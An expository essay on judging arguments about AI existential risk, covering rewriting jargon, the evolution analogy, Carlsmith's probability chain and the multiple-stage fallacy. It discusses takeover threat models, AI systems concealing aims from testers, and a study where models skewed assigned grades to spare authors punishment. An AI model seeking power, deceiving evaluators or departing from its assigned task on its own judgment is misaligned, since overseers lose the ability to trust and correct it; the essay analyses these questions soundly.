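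Replacing a technical term with its meaning can make a gap in an argument easier to see. A sceptic might say that a chatbot can't carry out a plan because it is "only an autoregressive next-token predictor". In plain words, the claim is that it can't carry out a plan because it writes by choosing one small piece of text after another. But a chess program chooses one move at a time and still plays to win, so working one step at a time doesn't rule out carrying out a plan. Chatbots may still be bad at it for other reasons.

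What the reader should conclude depends on what the rewriting turns up:

| Result of rewriting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The plain version is short, has every step and supports the same conclusion | The difficulty was in the wording, and the author overcomplicated the argument |
| The plain version repeats itself or doesn't say how the effect comes about | The term covered a gap, which a fuller source may fill |
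| Every definition needs several more definitions | The subject is hard, at least for this reader |
| Only a weaker conclusion follows | The wording made the argument sound stronger than it was |

If a technical term stands in for a missing step in an argument, the author may have left the step out because they were writing for specialists. The omission counts against the argument only if its best defenders can't supply the step either.

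### When simplifying removes the argument

Rewriting an argument can also fail. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a post about communicating AI risk ("Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the subject), criticizes people for shortening an argument's text without considering which information it needs. The post says it relies on instinct and conversations rather than controlled tests, but its examples are specific enough to judge.

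A poster for the campaign group Pause AI tried to explain the difference between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that is capable at many different tasks. The poster gave the impression that an AGI is an AI that makes a chess AI. An AGI could do that, but this detail obscured the main point, that an AGI can do many different tasks.

Another example is a short version of the "second species" argument from AI Impacts' list. Its premise is that an orangutan uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan, and its question is whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The sentences are short and contain no jargon but are baffling. The post suggests asking instead whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

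The commenters disagreed about this change. One preferred the original question because it is about inventing something more powerful than yourself, which is what people may be doing with AI. Another objected that orangutans did not invent humans, and that the evolution of humans from other apes is practically no evidence about AI. That second objection is about whether the comparison supports the conclusion at all, so better wording can't resolve it.

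A simplified version can also change the conclusion without anyone noticing. The post gives two rewrites of a third argument, that developers don't understand how their AI systems work inside. One is by a human and the other is by the chatbot Claude. Claude's version is clearer about training, which it describes as repeatedly tweaking a random system until it does what people want. But the human version ends by warning that unwanted behaviour by a powerful AI could be "catastrophic", while Claude's says that the problems could be "really big and harmful". That description would also fit a week-long power cut, so someone could accept Claude's version without accepting any claim about existential risk.

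Both rewrites make it easier to see a weak step in the argument, from "nobody fully understands how this works" to "it may well behave in unwanted ways". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so ignorance of a mechanism doesn't always lead to disaster. The argument needs a reason to think that such ignorance is more dangerous with AI, for example that AI will be used in situations very unlike the ones its makers tested.

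Professional writers lose content in the same way. The MIT News article *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* reports that participants used centre-embedding in their laws "but not for the descriptions" they wrote for visitors. In the paper, about a quarter of the sentences in those descriptions contained centre-embedding. The article is easier to read than the paper, but it gives the impression that people stop using legalese entirely when they write for visitors.

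People who simplify an argument tend to drop quantities, conditions (such as "if" and "unless") and words that set the strength of the claim (such as "may" and "most"), so it helps to compare the simplified version with the original. If one of these is missing and an objection now looks decisive, the objection may apply only to the simplified version.

Whether wording is plain also depends on the reader. A drama teacher who commented on the post thought about roughly 100 people he regularly deals with and guessed that ten would understand its improved examples if they spent 20 seconds on them. A summary those ten understand may leave the others with only a slogan.

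### The evolution comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, it will kill everyone. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* notes that the text often limits this claim to a superintelligence built with techniques like today's, a condition the title leaves out. Someone who knows only the title might think they have refuted the book by describing a safer technique that nobody has invented yet.

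One of the book's main comparisons is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it didn't make them care about doing so. It gave them drives that usually had that result, such as a liking for sex, and then humans invented contraception, which let them have sex without having children. The book suggests that AI training may likewise produce systems whose drives fit what their makers want during training but not later.

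Many reviewers objected to this way of arguing. Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, remarks that every chapter opens with a parable. Collier's *More Was Possible* says that some of the book's examples "don't quite make sense" and that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who takes the risk seriously but rejects the book's near-certainty, complains that it gives "metaphors and parables instead of arguments" and mostly ignores the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning.

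Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, published a long reply. He says that the book gives simple arguments and then spends many words on intuition, because that is what helps uninformed readers most. He also goes through five differences that the blogger had listed:

| Claimed difference | Harms's reply |
|---|---|
| Developers deliberately train AI to behave well in new situations, and evolution did not | This matters, but developers would have to prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet, as evolution failed to do with condoms |
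| Evolution worked through drives such as the desire for sex, while training aims an AI directly at its goal | Chatbots have acquired drives too, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted lyrics, and nothing in training selects directly for moral behaviour |
| Evolution can't carry out a long-term plan | Neither can reinforcement learning, though the people who run it can, and that helps |
| Evolution selected for fitness, not for caring about fitness | Training also rewards what a system does, not what it believes |
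| AI systems behave well in training more reliably than animals maximise their fitness | Animals live in much messier environments, and a high score in training doesn't show that a system has the goals people want |

The first and third differences are both that someone is in charge of the training and can inspect the results. When Harms asked about the fourth, the blogger said he had meant the same thing and compared it to selective breeding. Harms agrees that this difference is important. Dog breeding may therefore be a closer comparison than natural selection, and it has mostly produced friendly animals. But breeders never had to assess a dog that understood the assessment and could adjust its behavior to it, and Harms expects AI systems to become harder to fool during assessments as they improve.

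Swapping one animal comparison for another won't settle much, so it makes sense to apply the rewriting test and take the animals out. Harms points to a passage that already does so. If you train an AI to paint your barn red, it may end up caring about red barns, or bright colours, or smooth arm movements, or your approval. Each of these would produce a red barn. The argument then goes:

1. Training rewards behaviour.
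2. Many different motives can produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't show which motives a system has.
4. In new situations, those motives may lead to different behaviour.

This is an argument, and it doesn't mention evolution. To that extent the complaint about parables is wrong, and anyone who dismisses the book's concern because humans aren't AI systems has responded to the illustration but not the reasoning. But the barn passage is in the book's online supplement, although the supplement refers back to the end of chapter 4. The complaint is therefore fairer as a criticism of how the book presents its case to readers who won't look further.

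The rewriting also makes clear that the argument supports only the conclusion that developers can't be sure what an advanced AI would do in new situations. To reach "everyone dies", it would also have to show that most of the motives that training might produce would be fatal to humans if a powerful system acted on them, and that developers would not find and correct them first. The example of evolution can't establish these claims because it is a single case. It shows that selection can produce drives that later stop serving what it selected for, but not how often this happens or how bad the results usually are.

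Miller argued that the book has a different gap, because it never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. In a later note to a repost of his *Book Review*, he pointed to contrary evidence from the AI company Anthropic, which asked AI models to grade transcripts. When the models learned that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When they learned that a positive grade would lead to punishment, that figure fell to 3%. The models clearly took the consequences of their grades into account, which is some evidence against the idea that they only do the task they are given. It is weaker evidence that they want anything in Miller's sense, because a system that had merely learned to avoid hurting people might give the same grades.

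## Laying out the steps and combining their probabilities

Without the animals, the barn argument was four short lines that clearly fell far short of showing that "everyone dies". Readers can lay out a whole case for or against catastrophe in the same way, then estimate the probability of each step. Multiplying the probabilities is easy. Estimates usually go wrong before that, because someone chose the wrong steps or forgot to consider how each step, if it held, would change the probability of the next.

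### Writing the argument as premises

It helps to start by stating the conclusion precisely, including how strong the claim is and what date it applies to. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to assess, but people can disagree usefully about whether "AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070". The next step is to list everything that would have to be true for that conclusion to follow, including what the author took for granted.

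The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* does this for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lists three premises that the book argues for at length:

1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. Such an AI will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
3. Every existing plan for preventing this will fail.

The article adds that the book relies on two more premises that are just as important but that it barely argues for. A critic who attacks only the three listed premises could miss the weakest part of the case.

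To find out which premises an argument needs, one can remove them one at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, refuting the removed premise achieves little. All three of the premises above are needed, but some famous claims about AI aren't, such as the claim that AI will leap from harmless to overwhelming within days. Harms says that the speed of the change isn't essential to the book's core argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says the same of his own version, which also doesn't need a single AI to rule the world. He points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no one human rules them.

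Speed still affects the probabilities, because slower change gives people more time to notice and fix problems. Showing that a sudden leap is unlikely therefore lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't refute the argument for the risk.

The conclusion may also combine several claims. Harms separates the book's title claim from two others, that people will plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods and that governments should act to stop them. A reader who expects a worldwide ban could accept the title claim and still think extinction unlikely.

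### Checking that words keep one meaning

An argument can seem valid only because a word changes its meaning on the way. This is called equivocation, as in "banks hold money, and rivers have banks, so rivers hold money". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think a common argument about AI makes this mistake:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
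2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon say that the first premise, about losing control, needs "general intelligence", which includes the ability to ask whether one's own goals are worth pursuing. The second premise, about goals, is plausible only for "instrumental intelligence", the ability to find effective means to a given end. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the second premise is false, because a system that can question its goals might give up the bad ones. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, the first premise is false. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could still cause serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

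A defender of the argument can reply by choosing one meaning and sticking to it. Carlsmith, for instance, hardly uses the word "intelligence" in his premises. He writes about "APS systems", which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and understand well enough what they could gain from having power over people. None of this requires a system to question its goals. Defenders still have to show that such a system would be capable of escaping human control, but the charge of equivocation no longer applies.

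The other reply is that a system able to question its goals might keep them anyway, since it would have to judge them by values it already has. Carlsmith gives the example of a sophisticated AI programmed to lose at chess. He doubts that greater intelligence would make it see that it ought to win, even after it had learned what people mean by "right". This is more an intuition than a proof, but he also points out that intelligent, strategic humans have committed atrocities, which is some evidence that intelligence doesn't reliably improve goals.

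Even with one meaning throughout, the argument's two premises may show only that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, not how likely that is. Carlsmith notes that the second premise is about what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and good goals could still tend to go together in practice.

People sometimes fill this gap by adding that most possible goals are bad for humans. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a reply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) case for AI risk, shows how this can go wrong with an example about guessing how many children a stranger has. You could reason that the answer is a whole number that a computer could store in 32 bits, and that almost all such numbers are greater than a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children. This reasoning replaces what you know about people with a much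 vaguer fact about numbers. Arguing from "most possible goals are bad" to "a trained system's goals will probably be bad" would be the same mistake, because developers don't pick goals at random. The barn argument avoids this mistake because it is only about motives that would have produced a red barn in training.

Equivocation also makes people seem to disagree when they don't. Harms says that no existing AI is aligned, while Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger he was answering, thinks that today's chatbots are nice and friendly. A commenter on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, on the forum LessWrong pointed out that some people call a system aligned if it is safe enough to use, and others only if it fits human values perfectly in every case. A chatbot could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

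Commenters also disagreed about what the blogger meant by RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly. Harms had criticized this specific method. One commenter replied that the blogger was using the name loosely for current alignment methods, and Harms admitted that much of his criticism might then not apply. Another commenter thought the blogger hadn't used the term consistently in either sense. Readers can't judge whether a 70% estimate for "RLHF works" is too high until they know which meaning is intended.

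### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

The conclusion of a conjunctive argument needs every one of its steps to hold. Multiplying conditional probabilities works for three steps as it did for two:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Three steps at 90% each therefore give 73%, and ten give 35%.

The conclusion of a disjunctive argument follows if any one of several routes holds. If the routes are independent, meaning that whether some hold doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that at least one holds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing. Three independent routes at 10% each give 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If instead no two routes can hold together, we add their probabilities and get 30%. If all three hold in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is only 10%.

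The same view can be written as a list of steps to catastrophe or as a list of ways to survive. As another of the LessWrong commenters pointed out, if catastrophe needs three things to happen, humanity survives if any one of them does not. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call such routes to safety "survival stories". In one, AI systems become extremely powerful but don't destroy humanity because people succeed in aligning them. The probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%, so anyone who estimates them separately and gets 30% and 95% has made a mistake.

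### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It's probably the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a conjunctive argument about AI. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
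| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
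| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, assuming that the three premises above that one in the table were true. He gave a 14% chance that all four were true.

He gave his two lowest probabilities to the difficulty of building safe systems and to the step from serious damage to the loss of human control. He thought that training systems strongly against visible power-seeking might do a lot to make them safe, and that tests would reveal many problems unless the systems deceived the testers. He also noted that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of humans losing control, and that governments might respond to such damage with recalls, new laws or bans. But he acknowledged that a warning doesn't guarantee a response, since scientists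 first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the climate problem is still unsolved.

The 5% is a lower bound on the probability of AI systems seizing power, since this could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. He left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

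In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't specify which premises he had changed his mind about, but small changes would be enough. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60% gives 12%. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first two premises certain gets 9.9% without changing anything else. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

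Even with a range that wide, the exercise is useful because other people can see where they disagree with Carlsmith. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%, and attributed the difference to his greater optimism about possible remedies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shah used Carlsmith's premises, and any fault in how Carlsmith divided up the problem would affect both answers.

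### Starting from survival instead

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, found that sort of fault in Carlsmith's report. According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he was concerned that Carlsmith had treated the risk as conjunctive when it might be more natural to treat it as disjunctive. The review includes a similar objection, that Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe when he could have asked whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

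An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose lasting safety requires researchers to find a reliable way of aligning powerful AI, every developer who could build such an AI to use it, and the method to keep working as the systems improve. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before it, lasting safety has about a 34% chance. Catastrophe then seems to have a 66% chance, even though each step is likely to succeed.

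That figure is also misleading, because failing to reach lasting safety isn't the same as suffering a catastrophe by 2070. People might not have built such systems by then, or might keep containing their failures one at a time. Soares's point is still a good reason to try both framings, because someone listing the steps to a catastrophe can easily forget how much may have to go right to avoid one.

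Counting routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* presents this as the reverse of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each give a total of about 65%. But if every route requires an AI with dangerous goals, and there is only a 15% chance that anyone will build one, the total can't exceed 15%, however many routes a writer lists.

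### A 2.6% estimate and the objections to it

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the risk from misaligned superintelligence. Each stage is a way humanity might escape, and each probability is conditional on the earlier ways having failed. The wording below follows a paraphrase by Harms, which the blogger accepted.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
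|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes such systems safe enough | 70% | 0.3 |
| Researchers find other methods that work, and developers use them | 70% | 0.3 |
| People catch the AI systems being dangerous, shut them down and ban them | 60% | 0.4 |
| The AI systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger calls a risk of that size insane and thinks the world should do far more about it.

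Harms objects that the estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's term. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes it as listing the stages that an outcome requires, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to 1.6%. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove Silver's estimate wrong, but the estimate is suspicious because a candidate who has passed several stages has shown that he is stronger than he seemed at the start. If the chances had risen from 50% to 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 95% as he passed each stage, the answer would have been 23%.

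According to Yudkowsky, the fallacy has three parts. People don't adjust their probabilities for later stages enough when they suppose that an earlier stage has happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look unlikely. Harms finds all three in the blogger's estimate.

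His best objection is that the blogger double counts some of his reasons. The blogger thinks other alignment methods would probably work, partly because developers could steer systems through reinforcement learning and train them in many different environments. But that stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed, and these are largely the same techniques. The last stage has a similar problem. The blogger suggests that an AI might be unable to defeat humanity because it would need to run experiments that it couldn't hide. But this stage assumes that people either didn't catch the AI or failed to stop it, so it may no longer need to hide.

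The estimate also leaves out some ways disaster could happen. Harms mentions people misusing an obedient AI, one rogue system threatening everyone while most others are safe, and humans gradually losing out to AI systems without any attack. The blogger counted misuse separately, at 8%. Adding this to the 2.6% gives a total of about 10.6% if the two outcomes never overlap, so a critic who quotes only the 2.6% understates how worried he is.

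Harms would prefer to use just two stages. First, people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning. Second, if they do build it, things might still turn out fine. This separates the chance of a ban from the danger of the technology, which is what the book's title is about. On the blogger's own figures, if people built such systems and nobody could shut down a dangerous one, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Much of the gap between that and 2.6% comes from his hope that people would react in time, and Harms thinks people who reacted that way would be agreeing with the book rather than refuting it.

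The blogger knew about the fallacy and defended himself in advance. He said that at each stage he was explicitly assuming the earlier ones had failed, and that even a misaligned AI that had given no warning would not be certain to kill everyone. He also argued that people make the opposite mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when they fail to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. He thought Silver's case was different because a Trump who had passed the first three stages would very likely have passed the rest.

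This defence shows that he was using the right formula, but not that his numbers are right. If ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is harder than he thinks, so other methods would be more likely to fail too. Suppose we raise their chance of failure from 30% to 60%. A system that had got past both kinds of method might also be good at hiding its aims, so suppose we raise the chance that people fail to stop it, from 40% to 70%. The product is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 9%. Neither writer proposed these figures, but they are no less reasonable than the originals, and they more than triple the answer.

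### How shared causes mislead people

The stages of an argument often depend on the same underlying facts. Suppose there are five stages on the way to a catastrophe, and you think two models of the world are equally likely. In the dangerous model, alignment is hard and AI systems are good at hiding their aims, so each stage has a 0.9 chance of happening. In the safe model, each has a 0.3 chance.

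Each stage has an average probability of 0.6 across the two models, and multiplying that average over five stages gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. But only one of the models is true. The chance of all five stages is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if it is the dangerous one, and 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, if it is the safe one. These average to 30%, almost four times the 8% estimate.

We can also get 30% by multiplying, as long as we update after each stage. Before the first stage, there is a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance that the dangerous model is true and the stage happens, and a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance that the safe model is true and the stage happens. If the stage does happen, the dangerous model's share is 0.45 out of 0.60, or 75%. Continuing in the same way gives:

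| Stage | Credence in the dangerous model beforehand | Chance that the stage happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

Multiplying the last column gives 30%. Somebody who answered "60%" every time would have estimated each stage fairly on its own but been badly wrong about the total. Carlsmith lists this as a weakness of his method, because people may struggle to fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

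Updating can also lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. If ordinary training failed in an obvious way, developers might work harder on other methods and governments might step in, which would make the later stages less likely. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether early failures would be visible. The blogger expects some AI to attempt something terrible before any AI is capable of taking over, and he thinks people would then shut the technology down. Harms expects many of the early signs to look harmless, and thinks governments might react even to a disaster by racing to build their own systems. Their disagreement is over a crux, a question whose answer would change one side's view of the main claim, and readers learn more from it than from the difference between their final percentages.

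### The same mistake on the alarmed side

Harms shows how easily the method can make doom look likely instead. Humanity can survive superintelligence for a century only if it survives each year. Someone who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 might think 99% a sensible estimate of the chance of surviving it. But multiplying that estimate across a hundred years gives a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance of doom.

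The risks in different years share causes, just as the stages did. Suppose there's a 90% chance that superintelligence is completely safe and a 10% chance that it's dangerous, in which case it has a 10% chance of killing everyone each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, the same as before. But the total risk over the century is only about 10%, because people who had survived sixty years alongside a superintelligence would have excellent evidence that theirs was safe, and should no longer give 2093 a 1% risk.

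Harms uses similar arithmetic himself to dispute the blogger's 60% chance of a successful shutdown. He lists five things that would have to happen: the AI is frightening, people notice, they band together to stop it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows the blogger's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. "We would shut it down" does combine several claims, but the steps aren't independent. Governments that had banded together and defeated an AI would probably be more willing than usual to ban it afterwards. Even if we accept one in three, the blogger's overall estimate rises only from 2.6% to 4.4%.

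### Why it is still worth splitting an argument up

The formula for combining conditional probabilities is correct, although some people react to the multiple-stage fallacy by distrusting any estimate that comes from multiplication. The errors come from what people put into the formula. Carlsmith defends his method by arguing that some outcomes require many things to happen, and that squeezing an argument into a few premises, or guessing at the conclusion directly, can hide how many.

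A reader might, for example, give "We could just switch it off" a 90% chance of being true before noticing the six assumptions behind it. If each assumption had an 85% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all six held would be 38%. They aren't independent, since a company that watches its systems closely is probably also better at stopping them. Given those 85% estimates, the right figure is therefore between 38% and 85%, which gives the reader a reason to doubt the 90%. An alarmed reader who puts 90% on "a superintelligence would kill us all" should split that claim up in the same way.

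A few checks catch most of the errors in this section, and they take little time once the premises are on paper:

1. Before giving a number to a later premise, write two sentences describing a world in which all the earlier ones have come true, and say what people there would have learned.
2. Make sure that no reason supports two different stages.
3. Merge the premises into two or three and estimate again. If the answer changes a lot, look for the premise that accounts for it.
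4. Estimate the opposite outcome separately, and see whether the two figures add up to 100%.
5. Add something for routes that the list leaves out.

Carlsmith restated his own six-premise argument in two of these ways. A version with three premises gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2, or about 5%, and versions that asked for the chance of survival gave about 95%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to his six premises. Asking a friend who hasn't seen the first answer would be a better test.

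All these estimates assume that the argument contains no mistake, but even a rough range can be enough to make a decision. The $1 billion precaution described earlier was worth buying if the risk was above 1%. The blogger's 2.6% is above that, and so is almost all of Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%, so they could agree to buy it without settling anything else. If a more expensive precaution were worth buying only above a 20% risk, the blogger would refuse. Carlsmith's answer would depend on which end of his range he believed, and he would have to go back to the two premises at 40% to decide which.

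## Long arguments nobody has fully checked, and short replies to them

The estimates in the last section assumed that the reasoning behind them contained no mistakes. That is fairly safe for five premises on one page, but not for a technical case with a hundred steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, all hundred steps are right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Errors tend to cluster because some authors are more careful than others, so for the same average error rate, the chance of a flawless argument is somewhat higher than that. Some errors also don't affect the conclusion. But a reader who can't check the steps doesn't know how careful the author was.

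Each probability here is the chance that the author reasoned correctly, whereas in multiplying the stages of a catastrophe it was the chance that an event would happen.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure assumes that their own argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

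P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it isn't. The table applies the formula to a reassuring report, using figures from Ord and colleagues, and to an alarming argument, using invented figures.

| | Reassuring report | Alarming argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | 1 in a billion | 90% |
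| Chance that the argument is unsound | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | just over 1 in a million | 46% |

For the alarming argument, the sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.46, roughly half the argument's own estimate of 0.9. For the reassuring report, almost the whole sum comes from the second product, 0.001 × 0.001, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate. In both cases, doubt about the argument moves the reader towards what they would have believed without it.

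The fact that nobody has checked an argument is therefore a good reason to lower an alarming estimate, but rarely a reason to ignore it. To lower the estimate from 46% to 5%, a reader would have to be about 97% sure that the argument was unsound. Even a reader who was certain of that would still have their initial estimate of 2%, which is above the 1% threshold for the $1 billion precaution in the first section.

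The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, but people often treat this chance as 100% when they find a mistake in a safety report, or as 0% when they find one in a case for doom. The overall risk estimate can also depend heavily on this number. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million in the reassuring case lowers the overall risk to about two in a billion. A reader who has good reasons, independent of the report, to expect safety can therefore ignore most of the correction.

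Ord and colleagues admit that their paper might be wrong too. But even if their method had only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

### How often careful work goes wrong

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher still, because journals don't retract every flawed paper. People also make mistakes in simple sums, and hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though they have every reason to be careful.

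The paper separates three kinds of failure:

- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- The model can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected what one form of lithium would do in the explosion.
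- The underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

An argument is sound only if it avoids all three kinds of failure. Asking a second person to repeat the sums can catch the first kind, but it would not have caught Kelvin's error, because that person would have got the same answer.

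### The collider case

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole, or "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists used a version of this reasoning to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

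The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The case supports both halves of the formula, since experts had relied on an unsound argument about the end of the world for five years, but its conclusion still held after the correction.

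For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a better kind of safety case in 2008. They argued that:

1. Any black holes should evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't, they could threaten the Earth only by quickly losing their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't do.
3. If they could do that too, any that were able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

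An argument that depends on thirty steps in a row is weaker than any one of them, because a single failure breaks it. Three separate arguments for the same conclusion support it better than any one alone, because all three would have to fail. If each had a 10% chance of failing and they were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. They share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, but having three still helps a lot. Readers of a long argument can ask whether its length comes from more steps that must all hold or from more separate support for the conclusion.

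Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied with the report. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the risk of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would need to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had given a good reason for a figure that low. This is a fair criticism of the report but weak evidence of danger, since they had no good reason for a higher figure either.

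Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a figure might be right if every assumption holds, but nobody can be that sure of their assumptions.

Ord and colleagues argue that such tiny doubts don't forbid everyday acts like dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil to the end of the world, they say, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The worry about tiny doubts also has little to do with AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. At those probabilities, doubt about the argument usually affects the estimate less than the choice of premises does, and such doubt often lowers the estimate.

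### When experts can't agree on whether there is a flaw

Even in mathematics, experts can fail to agree on whether an argument contains a serious mistake, as the dispute over the abc conjecture shows. The conjecture is, roughly, that when two whole numbers a and b have no common factor, their sum c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c.

Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician in Kyoto, announced a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, using a theory he had developed largely alone. *Latest on abc*, a 2017 post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, estimates that checking it required reading nearly 500 pages, or 350 in a colleague's version. The main theorem takes five and a half pages to state, and its proof is essentially that it follows from the definitions.

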